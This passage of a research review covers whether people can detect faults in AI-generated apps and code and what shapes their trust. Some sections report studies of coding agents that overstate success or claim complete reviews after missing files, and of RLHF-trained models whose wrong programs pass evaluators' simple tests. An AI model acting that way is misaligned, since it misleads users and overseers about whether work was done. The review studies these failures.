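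Running an app can therefore reveal that code which looks right doesn't work, but a clumsy tester may blame the app for their own mistake. People are probably better at operating an app than a 2025 AI agent, and current agents are much better too. Running the app should still help people discover that it doesn't work, provided they try the function that is broken.

### How verdicts on unchanged models drift

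Ratings can also change over time when the thing people are rating does not. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Voters there compare two anonymous chat answers and can choose either one, call a tie, or say that both are bad.

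The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. For 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase for every pair. The rise persisted when the researchers controlled for prompt difficulty and website changes. It also appeared among votes from the same network address over time, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain it.

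Voters became more likely to reject both answers, but no better or worse at choosing the stronger model. In 2024, when the site collected most of the votes, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that had a winner, with no trend up or down. This comparison is loose because the researchers defined the stronger model by its record in the votes, not by whether its answers were correct.

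Chen and colleagues attribute the change to rising standards as people got used to better AI. They could not tell whether voters expected more or were examining the answers more closely. The votes were on chat answers, and nobody appears to have repeated the analysis for apps.

If app users have changed in the same way, an average ease rating of 3.85 from 2025 isn't directly comparable with one from late 2026. Trust could fall even if the apps stayed the same or improved. Side-by-side comparisons would be less affected, but they can't replace absolute ratings. A person who trusts app A more than app B might trust both or neither, so the comparison can't show whether the overall level of trust is too high.

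One solution is to include some unchanged items in every round of ratings. For 18 chat models, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from votes on other models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.4 to 0.2 points a month. A long-running study of apps could make the same correction using a few reference apps. If testers had already established which of these worked, the study could also show whether users were getting better at rejecting the faulty ones or just rejecting more apps, working or not.

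## Experiments on whether users can find errors

Researchers can test whether people notice faults by giving them AI-generated work with known errors and counting how many they catch. Most of these experiments use data analyses, code or written answers instead of apps. They are still relevant because someone who misses an error after being warned to look for it probably won't find a similar one in ordinary use.

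### Business users who read about the AI's work

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied ten professionals in marketing, sales or business development, a group much like the makers who can't read code. All had a degree and used marketing data at least monthly, but none had worked in programming or data science. Each judged eight AI analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical TV company.

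The AI, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and ran code for each analysis, then explained its methods and results in plain language. Participants saw only the explanation. Virk and Liu had checked each explanation against the code and corrected it where necessary, so participants had the advantage of a checked explanation, which most makers lack.

Participants also had good reason to be suspicious. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words and list its shortcomings. The three best performers each earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

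The flaws included these:

| Request | Flaw in the AI's work | What a reader needs to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gain in sales from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tested only $1,000 | Technical knowledge or general reasoning |
| Adjust the factors that drive sales to maximise them | It adjusted competitors' online advertising, which the company can't control | Knowledge of marketing |
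| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignored holidays | Knowledge of marketing |
| Choose the model that best predicts sales | It gave the error as about 134 million, in squared units that are hard to interpret | Technical knowledge or general reasoning |

Participants did not consistently detect any flaw. Many flaws were noticed by only one person, and some that could have led to a bad business decision went unnoticed. Lack of technical training doesn't fully explain why participants missed flaws, since 72% of the flaws they identified involved technical content. They also made some mistaken criticisms, such as that the AI should have used more of the data for testing its model than for training it.

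Participants missed omissions more often than explicit mistakes. Most overlooked the missing holidays, although marketers know that holidays affect sales. When the task was to create new variables that would help predict sales, nobody named any that the AI should have added. Readers can only notice an omission by thinking of what should be there. This matters for apps because missing safeguards caused more than half of the security flaws that Deng and colleagues found.

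All eight analyses contained at least one flaw, so the study can't show how often participants would have criticised sound work. Without that rate, d' can't be calculated, and a participant who objected to everything might have done well.

### Clearer steps and listed alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlooked the AI's decisions because they were hard to spot in paragraphs, or accepted them because no alternative came to mind. They tested both ideas on 18 new people, using new AI responses to the same eight tasks. Each person saw four analyses laid out in separate steps, and four that also listed two plausible alternatives to each step. Nine people saw each version of each analysis.

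The clearest difference was in how many people noticed that the AI had tested only one price. The last column, calculated from the counts, gives the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate.

| How the explanation was presented | Found the pricing flaw | Plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 | 52% to nearly 100% |
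| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 | 14% to 79% |

These numbers don't establish that separate steps help, though they may well. If the presentation made no difference, chance would produce a gap as unusual as the one between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 about 14% of the time. Virk and Liu also singled out this flaw because it was the only one for which separate steps substantially improved detection, and among so many flaws, one is likely to show a large gap by luck. The AI responses also differed between the two surveys, so the flaw may have been easier to see in the second.

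People who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin on four of the eight tasks, but on three others they found fewer than people who saw only the steps. Even alternatives that pointed directly at a flaw often had little effect. The extra flaws people found were not directly related to the alternatives they saw, so Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives may have made people think more carefully in general.

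A sample of ten is enough to show that motivated professionals can miss serious flaws after repeated warnings, but it is too small to estimate how often they do. If none of the ten noticed a flaw, as many as a quarter of similar people might still notice it. A study would need about 93 people for each presentation it compared to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 70% in the share who notice a flaw.

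### Confidence in insecure code

People can also become more confident in faulty work when an AI helps them produce it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues randomly assigned 33 people to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without one. All the participants could program, and two-thirds were undergraduates. They had up to two hours for a set of short tasks they knew were related to security. The table shows the share of each group that wrote a secure solution to each of four tasks.

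| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify who sent it | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% |

Results on a fifth task, in C programming, were mixed. But on all five tasks, people with AI rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did.

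One participant asked the AI for a function that adds commas to a number, then tested it. The function passed the tests even though it set aside too little memory for its result.

This experiment is weaker evidence than its title suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined all the tasks and controlled for participants' backgrounds, the effect of AI on security narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). They also report that on the message-signing task, trust in the AI averaged 1.0 among people with secure answers and 3.53 among people with insecure ones. But only one of the 33 people with AI wrote a secure answer to that task, so the 1.0 average is one person's rating.

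Later studies with newer models did not find that AI made code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers wrote a small web app in which users could log in and save links. A third used no AI, a third the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third the paid version. Among the 138 who submitted working apps, the average security score out of five was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant. At least 93% of each group left the app open to an attack in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended.

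Developers have remained overconfident, though. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, which used GPT-4o, and another without AI. The harder task was to write code that gets a user's permission to count the unread messages in their Gmail inbox. Copilot raised the share of developers whose code worked on this task from 45% to 91%.

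None of the solutions to either task was fully secure, although the developers knew that the researchers would assess security. When asked whether they had solved the task securely, developers said no in only 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but most developers in both conditions believed that their code was secure. On the Gmail task, Copilot doubled the number of working programs, so someone who judged the programs only by running them would see that improvement but miss the security flaws.

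Both studies used models from around 2024. Current models may write safer code, but that wouldn't make users better at recognising the remaining flaws.

### Evaluators who could run the programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes an AI correct more often or only more convincing. RLHF trains an AI to produce answers that people approve of, usually with an automated substitute for human judgments. The study also partly tests the expectation that people who run a program catch more errors than people who only read about it.

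For the programming test, the researchers hired ten computer science and electronic engineering students with Python experience. The students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct, confident verdict. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers trained the AI to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. They judged correctness by a fuller set averaging 34 tests per problem.

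In a separate test, 35 people had three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a long passage. The researchers trained that AI in two ways, on general human preferences and on judgements of similar answers.

| Test | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
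| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last two columns are false-trust rates.

The trained AI's faulty programs often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained AI's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original AI's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to locate. Carelessness does not explain why evaluators approved more wrong programs from the trained AI, since they spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

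Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found serious problems with the original study's training. In the question-answering test, the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The automatic judge was given none of the passage. The AI could therefore still learn to sound correct, but had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

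When they fixed these problems for the version based on general preferences and switched to a newer model, the result reversed, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming AI, although they found that its training had also cut off about a third of the problems.

This criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes an AI more misleading. It weakens the evidence about people less, because the evaluators were judging real programs, regardless of how the AI learned to write them. Even before the disputed training, they approved about 30% of the wrong programs, even though they could run them and had money at stake. That figure comes from only ten students and difficult, puzzle-like problems, so it can't be applied directly to apps.

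The experiment also illustrates a risk of training app-building AI on user approval. If users try only two or three obvious things, the AI could learn to make those things work and little else.

### Whether experts do better

No published experiment seems to have given the same faulty app to programmers and non-programmers. The available comparisons are mostly among people who can code, and they suggest that experience helps only modestly.

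In the Gemini experiment, developers with more years of programming experience wrote more secure apps. About five additional years raised the odds of passing each security check by either 23% or 43%; Jost and colleagues report both figures. Developers with security experience scored no higher than those without it. In the Codex experiment, people with security experience copied less of the AI's code on some tasks. On the database task, they copied 7% of the AI's outputs, compared with 25% for people without that experience. The two groups hardly differed on the message-signing task.

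Knowledge helps little if people don't think to apply it. In *Aware but Unprepared*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 61 undergraduates in a security class two programming tasks and an AI secretly trained to suggest insecure code. Most of the students had already completed a security course. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security, which is how most people would describe an app they wanted.

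On the first task, which involved encryption, 58 of the 61 students submitted the insecure code, including 28 of the 31 who had said beforehand that they distrusted the security of AI-written code. Two of the three who avoided the flaw had asked for a secure method in their prompts, so only one student saw the insecure suggestion and replaced it. That student was also the only one to catch the flaw in the second task.

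All three students who avoided the first flaw had expressed distrust, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that scepticism is a useful first step. But half the class had expressed distrust, so even if distrust made no difference, there was about a one in eight chance that all three would have expressed it.

Experts may do better when they know what a correct result should look like. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study in which 22 professional analysts checked AI-generated analyses. They began by asking what the AI had done, and when something looked wrong, they turned to whether the results made sense. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) reports that the more experienced analysts made more explicit efforts to work out what the data should look like and check it. She contrasts this with a spreadsheet user in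 another study who accepted a table of wrong numbers because it had the right shape.

The most useful expertise therefore probably depends on the fault. A nurse might notice that a medication app allows two doses too close together, and a programmer might check whether strangers can open the patient's records, but either might miss the problem the other found.

### What changes when people can use the app

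Very few experiments have people test a running app with known faults, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how many faults ordinary users find in an AI-generated app. Researchers could give people the apps that three projects have already used to evaluate automated testers. Vir and colleagues used AI to build four apps modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack, then planted 30 faults in them. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) provides AI-generated web apps with faults that people have identified and labelled. *WebTestPilot* (2026) added faults to existing web apps, including wrong values and buttons that do nothing.

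In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) gave 917 programming students AI-written code that ran but contained planted errors. Automated tests told the students when the code had failed, so the study shows how novices repair a fault they know about, but not whether they would have noticed it without the tests.

*Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) provides some evidence from usability inspections of software. Its four inspectors each found between 22% and 47% of the known problems, with an average of 34%, and took between 35 minutes and almost three hours. The known problems were only those that at least one of the four had found, so each inspector's true share may be lower. These problems, such as unsuitable input fields, were visible on the screen, so silent failures should be harder to find.

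Using an app gives people different information from reading about it. The table suggests what each would reveal about some typical faults.

| Fault | Reading how the app works | Using the app |
|---|---|---|
| A button does nothing | The description sounds right | Obvious on the first press |
| There is no way to cancel a booking | The reader has to notice that the description never mentions cancelling | Obvious to anyone who needs to cancel |
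| A scaffold calculator uses a safety factor of two instead of four | Visible to a reader who knows the rule | The answer looks ordinary |
| A sales report ignores holidays | The reader has to think of holidays | The chart looks complete |
| Strangers can open private records | The reader has to notice that nothing restricts access | Users see their own records as normal |

Virk and Liu's finding that people miss omissions may therefore not hold for missing features in a running app. Someone who wants to cancel a booking will notice that the button is missing. But people don't look for access rules during ordinary use, and when they can't see an app's method, even knowledgeable users can miss mistakes they would have caught by reading it. The best test would be to plant faults in a set of apps and have some people read accurate descriptions of the apps, some use them, and some do both.

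Most makers do get both, because the AI usually describes what it has built, but the description may be inaccurate. An experiment on video games suggests that an inaccurate description can mislead them. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for defects with or without an AI's opinion. The AI's help improved their accuracy overall, but when the AI was wrong, people were right 20.3% of the time with its help and 32.2% without it.

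## Experiments on what raises or lowers trust

A cue can change how much people trust software without giving them any information about whether it works. Researchers look for such cues by changing one at a time and keeping quality the same. If two groups read identical answers in different fonts and one group trusts them more, the font caused the extra trust. Other cues, such as a link to a reliable source, do carry information, so researchers need to check whether they raise trust more for good work than for bad. Most of these experiments used chat answers, pictures or text instead of apps.

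### Appearance and displayed abilities

Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, tested whether people trust an AI assistant more when it displays more abilities. They had 270 US Reddit users read a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an assistant beside it. About half saw one function, a summary of the post. The rest also saw topic tags and a fact-check. The researchers had checked all the text in advance, so having more functions did not make the assistant more or less accurate.

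Nine in ten participants correctly recalled whether the assistant had one function or several. But their ratings of its ability, integrity and benevolence, the three judgements behind trust in the 1995 model, did not reliably differ with the number of functions. There may still be a modest effect. The reported coefficient implies that people who saw three functions rated the assistant's ability about 0.2 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to nearly 0.5.

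Participants who considered the assistant versatile also tended to consider it intelligent, and those who considered it intelligent tended to trust it. The results from random assignment support the idea that adding features builds trust much less strongly than these correlations do. The experiment also tested only first impressions, because participants saw one fixed panel and had little chance to try the functions.

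In *Exploring the Influence of User Interface on User Trust in Generative AI*, Ahmadianmanzary and Ouhbi (2025) had nine master's students chat with ChatGPT and three imitations of it. The imitations had different avatars, and one also had a different font, but a hidden operator supplied them all with ChatGPT's answers. Technical problems ruled out two students. Five of the remaining seven named the imitation with a mechanical logo and robotic font among the least trustworthy tools.

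The ratings that the same seven students gave after using each imitation don't show this. On average, they rated the robotic version 3.86 out of five for trustworthiness and the version with a friendly avatar 3.71. Some also explained their choices by the content of the answers, which evidently varied between conversations. Seven people are too few to settle the matter, but six of them named ChatGPT itself among the most trustworthy tools, several citing its fame, even though all four tools gave them ChatGPT's answers.

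General information about AI may have little effect too. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) had 280 Italians read about the history of AI, its technical abilities, or how to make tiramisu. The participants then rated six imaginary AI systems, and the text they had read made no reliable difference to their trust. Their trust did vary with the system's purpose, and was highest for insurance, followed by medicine and then personal relationships. Because the systems were imaginary, these ratings reflect expectations that people may bring to an app before opening it.

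### Explanations

The best evidence on explanations comes from experiments that include both right and wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that gave wrong answers half the time. The researchers varied whether each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot. The last column, calculated from those percentages, gives d', the measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

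| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d' means people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study had gotten wrong.

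Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. If right and wrong answers are equally common, explanations help overall unless accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it probably is for advice about heart tablets.

Sources did better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. The links were real and mostly led to relevant, accurate pages, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who open links may also be more careful in general.

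Contradictions in explanations helped people reject wrong answers. People agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but only 70% when it contradicted itself. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Apps can contain similar contradictions, as the list of debtors in the school-trips app did.

Participants in a second experiment were closer to the position of someone who can't read code. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and maths problems from a very difficult entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged four right and four wrong AI answers and earned 25 cents per correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

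| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

According to the paper's abstract, seeing the AI's reasoning made people accept more answers, right or wrong, and only arguments for and against an answer helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Its d', a measure of how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was about the same as for arguments for and against.

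Arguments for and against produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, a promising drop of 7 points. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and chance alone would produce a difference that large at least 30% of the time.

In both experiments, a one-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, but the increase was larger for right answers. Explanations may therefore do more than persuade, perhaps because right answers are easier to explain convincingly.

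How helpful people found an explanation was a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. Palod and colleagues found that participants rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning only 57%. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

Explanations also raise trust in AI tools for code. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers gave average trust scores of 3.99 out of five with full explanations and 3.41 with little or no explanation. Without knowing how accurate the reviews were, we can't tell whether the extra trust was deserved.

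Twelve developers in the Gemini security experiment also cited the AI's informative explanations as a reason to trust its code. But Jost and colleagues report that, as a group, developers using Gemini trusted it less to write secure code (just over 4 out of 7) than in general (about 4.8).

### Expressed uncertainty

An AI's stated confidence can help users if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong, but AIs often sound too confident. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) concludes that people rely too much on overconfident answers. It cites research that attributes the overconfidence partly to training on human preferences, because people like answers that sound certain.

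Making an AI sound less certain can reduce reliance on wrong answers without making people better at recognising them. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier trials in which highlighting uncertainty about individual words reduced overreliance, but often slowed users down and did not consistently make their reliance more appropriate. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which showing users an AI's confidence improved the calibration of their trust but not the accuracy of their decisions. When the AI gave two answers the same confidence score, users couldn't tell which was right.

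In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), 192 people answered difficult medical questions with an AI's help. How finely the AI broke down its uncertainty affected both how much they relied on it and how they checked its answers. For an app, the most useful warning would probably name something the maker can test, such as "I haven't tested doses after midnight", rather than give a general confidence level, such as "I am 80% confident".

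### How often coding agents misreport their work

A coding agent is an AI that writes and runs code over many steps, like the AI in a prompt-to-app system. When it finishes, it usually reports what it did. For makers who can't read code, this report is the most direct claim they get about whether the app works.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. A claim could be wrong about something as minor as the number of files, so the 37% is not a rate of broken software. The developers had volunteered their logs from public projects and may differ from typical makers.

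The researchers separately examined 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated how successful the work was. In one case, a developer wanted to choose domains from a dropdown menu. The agent updated a form, built the program without errors and reported, "All changes are in place". But the page's other controls for adding and editing domains still used text boxes.

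In another case, an agent tested a plug-in using a stand-in for the program it had to work with. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, so the agent told the user the plug-in should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. Both agents had done real work and passed a real check, but they claimed more than they had checked.

Asking the agent to check again doesn't always help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to go through a feature item by item and confirm that it worked. The agent replied that all ten tasks were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

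Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false reports under controlled conditions. They gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as checking whether a payments service was ready for release, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. The 1,140 runs ended as follows:

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs |
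|---|---|---|
| The agent covered every file | 366 | 32% |
| It missed files and admitted this | 152 | 13% |
| It missed files and didn't mention this | 213 | 19% |
| It missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

The agent's report was misleading in 80% of the incomplete reviews. The rate was above 50% for every model, and more capable models reported gaps no more accurately. The researchers had designed the tasks to be demanding and to elicit this behaviour, so easier work would probably produce fewer misleading reports.

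By these counts, a confident report is only weak evidence that a review was complete. Before reading the report, a user could estimate a 32% chance that the review covered every file. If the report mentions no gap, the chance rises only to 37% (366 out of 988), assuming that no agent admitted to a gap when there wasn't one. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that covered every file missed 32%.

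An agent's admission of failure is much more informative than its claim of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building other AI agents and found that the records contradicted nine final reports. In all nine, the agent had claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure.

How often agents falsely report success depends heavily on the task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that agents reported success in only 3% of failed runs on one set of telecom tasks. Among coding agents that explicitly stated whether they had succeeded, the figure was 76%. Both percentages are shares of failed runs, so they aren't directly comparable to the 8.3% that Guo and colleagues found in their web-app tests, which is a share of all audited runs.

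### Whether users believe the reports

None of these measurements shows how often users believe a false report. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases in which a user had challenged a false report, and sorting out the problem took a median of three more user messages. But they could identify these cases only because someone had objected, so they can't tell how many users would have accepted the same reports.

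Some users evidently believe AI agents for a while when the agents misreport what they have done. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' accounts of agent failures, and 10.3% described this kind of misreporting. In one case, the agent reported changing all 15 files, and the user discovered only later that it had left one unchanged. The figure omits users who never discovered the problem, since they would not have written about it.

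Yang and colleagues suggest evaluating AI judges by giving them an overstated, an accurate and an overcautious report on the same work. Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct test with makers by giving each one the same faulty app with one of the three reports, then recording who tries the broken function before publishing. They should do the same with a working app, since the overcautious report might discourage people from publishing anything.

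### Labels showing that AI made something

An AI label can lower trust even when it gives no information about quality. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises several experiments that kept the content identical or equivalent. In 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, disclosing AI use reduced trust. In another study, 565 people rated identical paintings lower when they were labelled as AI-made. An older study found that readers preferred news articles labelled as written by a person, even though computer-written articles had scored higher for credibility when readers didn't know the source.

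Programmers report a similar attitude to code. In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of code reviewers said they initially trusted proposed changes written by AI less than those written by people, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI-written changes more. The survey didn't control for code quality, so the reviewers may have been right to be wary of the AI-written code they usually saw.

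No one has tested how an "AI-generated" label affects trust in apps, or whether it is a useful cue to their quality. The security audit of AI-generated apps didn't compare them with human-written ones. If every app in a collection is AI-generated, the label can't help anyone choose between them. It might lead people to test an app more carefully, or just to trust both good and bad apps less.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* also reports that the penalty appears when people believe that only some content comes from AI. The penalty might therefore fade if people came to assume that AI had built nearly every app.

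### Correcting the system

Makers spend much of their time asking the AI for changes, which could affect how much they trust its output. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, studied how correcting an AI affects people's opinion of it. In their first experiment, 107 people reviewed 90 pictures in which a simulated AI had tried to find human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces. The AI was right 80% of the time throughout, so people who made corrections had no reason to think its accuracy had changed.

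People who corrected the boxes viewed the system's change over time more negatively. The difference between the two groups' estimates of its accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance, and their trust ratings didn't differ significantly. The abstract says that corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, which fits the researchers' earlier study better than this one. Telling participants that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference.

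Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used an AI that classified passages as history or computer science. Some participants could also change the list of words the AI had treated as most important, but this had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that corrections reduce trust less when they are partly a matter of opinion, but the tasks differed in other ways too.

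The AI was always 80% accurate, but participants thought it became less accurate over the three rounds of the face experiment and more accurate in both text experiments. The researchers had excluded anyone who was poor at recognising individual errors, so even people who can spot faults may perceive a trend that doesn't exist. A maker who feels that an app is becoming more reliable would do better to count its failures.

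### From chat answers to apps

Nobody appears to have changed one of these cues on a complete AI-generated app and measured the effect on trust. Only studies of chat answers have found that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, and that sources help people tell them apart. The controlled experiments on labels used writing and pictures, and the feedback experiments used simple classifiers. Researchers have shown that coding agents often overstate their success, but not how much this affects users' trust.

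Explanations may be less persuasive when they accompany an app, because a maker can press a button and see whether it works. Participants in the entrance-exam experiment usually couldn't check an answer. But pressing buttons offers little protection against silent failures, where the maker may have only the AI's account to rely on.

An explanation could also discourage makers from checking. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when a chatbot gave a correct answer without sources, adding an explanation cut the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%. When the answer was wrong, the share fell from 65% to 28%. If makers respond the same way to an AI's description of an app, they may be no more likely to ask questions when the app is faulty than when it works.

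## Surveys and observation of people who build apps with AI

In an experiment, researchers choose the faults and usually tell people to judge something. Surveys, conversation logs and recordings can show what people do on their own projects, when nobody has told them to look for errors. But the researchers who used these methods did not test the finished programs. Their results describe how people check an AI's work and how much they say they trust it, but can't show whether the programs people trusted were the ones that worked.

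### What vibe coders say about checking

Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 vibe coders in early 2026, with 54 each of non-developers, novices and professionals. Non-developers had no formal training or professional experience in programming. Novices had taken courses, followed tutorials or done small projects, and professionals had worked with code in a job or in research.

Only 31.5% of the non-developers used vibe coding for web or mobile apps, while 59% used it for creative projects. Some may also be able to read code, since only 46% said they never coded without using AI in this way.

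Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows each group's median. Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant.

| Statement, paraphrased | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code sometimes looks right but misbehaves when run | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Vibe-coded programs are often fragile | 4 | 3 | 4 |
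| I trust AI code even if I don't fully understand it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| I run AI code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| When there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The groups had similar views on all six statements about code quality. People generally considered AI-generated code useful for prototypes but often flawed. Small differences between the groups may still exist, since Fawzy and colleagues recruited only enough people to reliably detect medium-sized ones.

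The groups differed more when asked how often they checked AI-generated code before using it. About 45% of professionals said "always", so more than half reported not always checking. About 45% of novices said "often". Only non-developers said "never", though one such answer would be enough to make this true. If 5% of all professionals never checked, a sample of 54 would still have about a 6% chance of including none of them.

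How often people check AI-generated code may depend more on their coding practice than on their job title. In a regression analysis, people had 15% higher odds of checking more often for each step up the scale of weekly hours spent coding without AI. After allowing for these hours and for experience of vibe coding, professionals did not differ significantly from non-developers. That comparison was imprecise, though, and professionals' odds of checking more often could have been anywhere from 17% lower to 134% higher.

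Fawzy and colleagues call the overall pattern a "perception-action gap". People at every level of experience know that AI-generated code can contain hidden faults, but those with less experience are less able to find and fix them. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they asked people about their behaviour rather than observing it.

Self-reports could overstate or understate the difference in how much professionals and non-developers check. People may exaggerate how careful they are, and professionals may feel more pressure to do so, which would make the real difference smaller than the answers suggest. But professionals may also use "checking" to mean reading the code and running automated tests, while non-developers may mean opening the app and pressing a few buttons. If so, the real difference is larger than the answers suggest. This would also explain why people say they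 usually run the code once to see if it works, yet deny running it without checking.

Knowing that AI-generated code is often fragile doesn't help people tell two apps apart when both look fine. People may therefore hold similar views of quality because they have seen similar news coverage, rather than because they are equally able to judge a particular program.

### What users do in conversations with Claude

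Conversation logs don't rely on self-report. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 multi-turn conversations with its AI model Claude from one week. An AI classifier recorded whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an app, code, a document or similar output.

| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced something (percentage points) |
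|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Provided examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the result over several exchanges | +9.7 |
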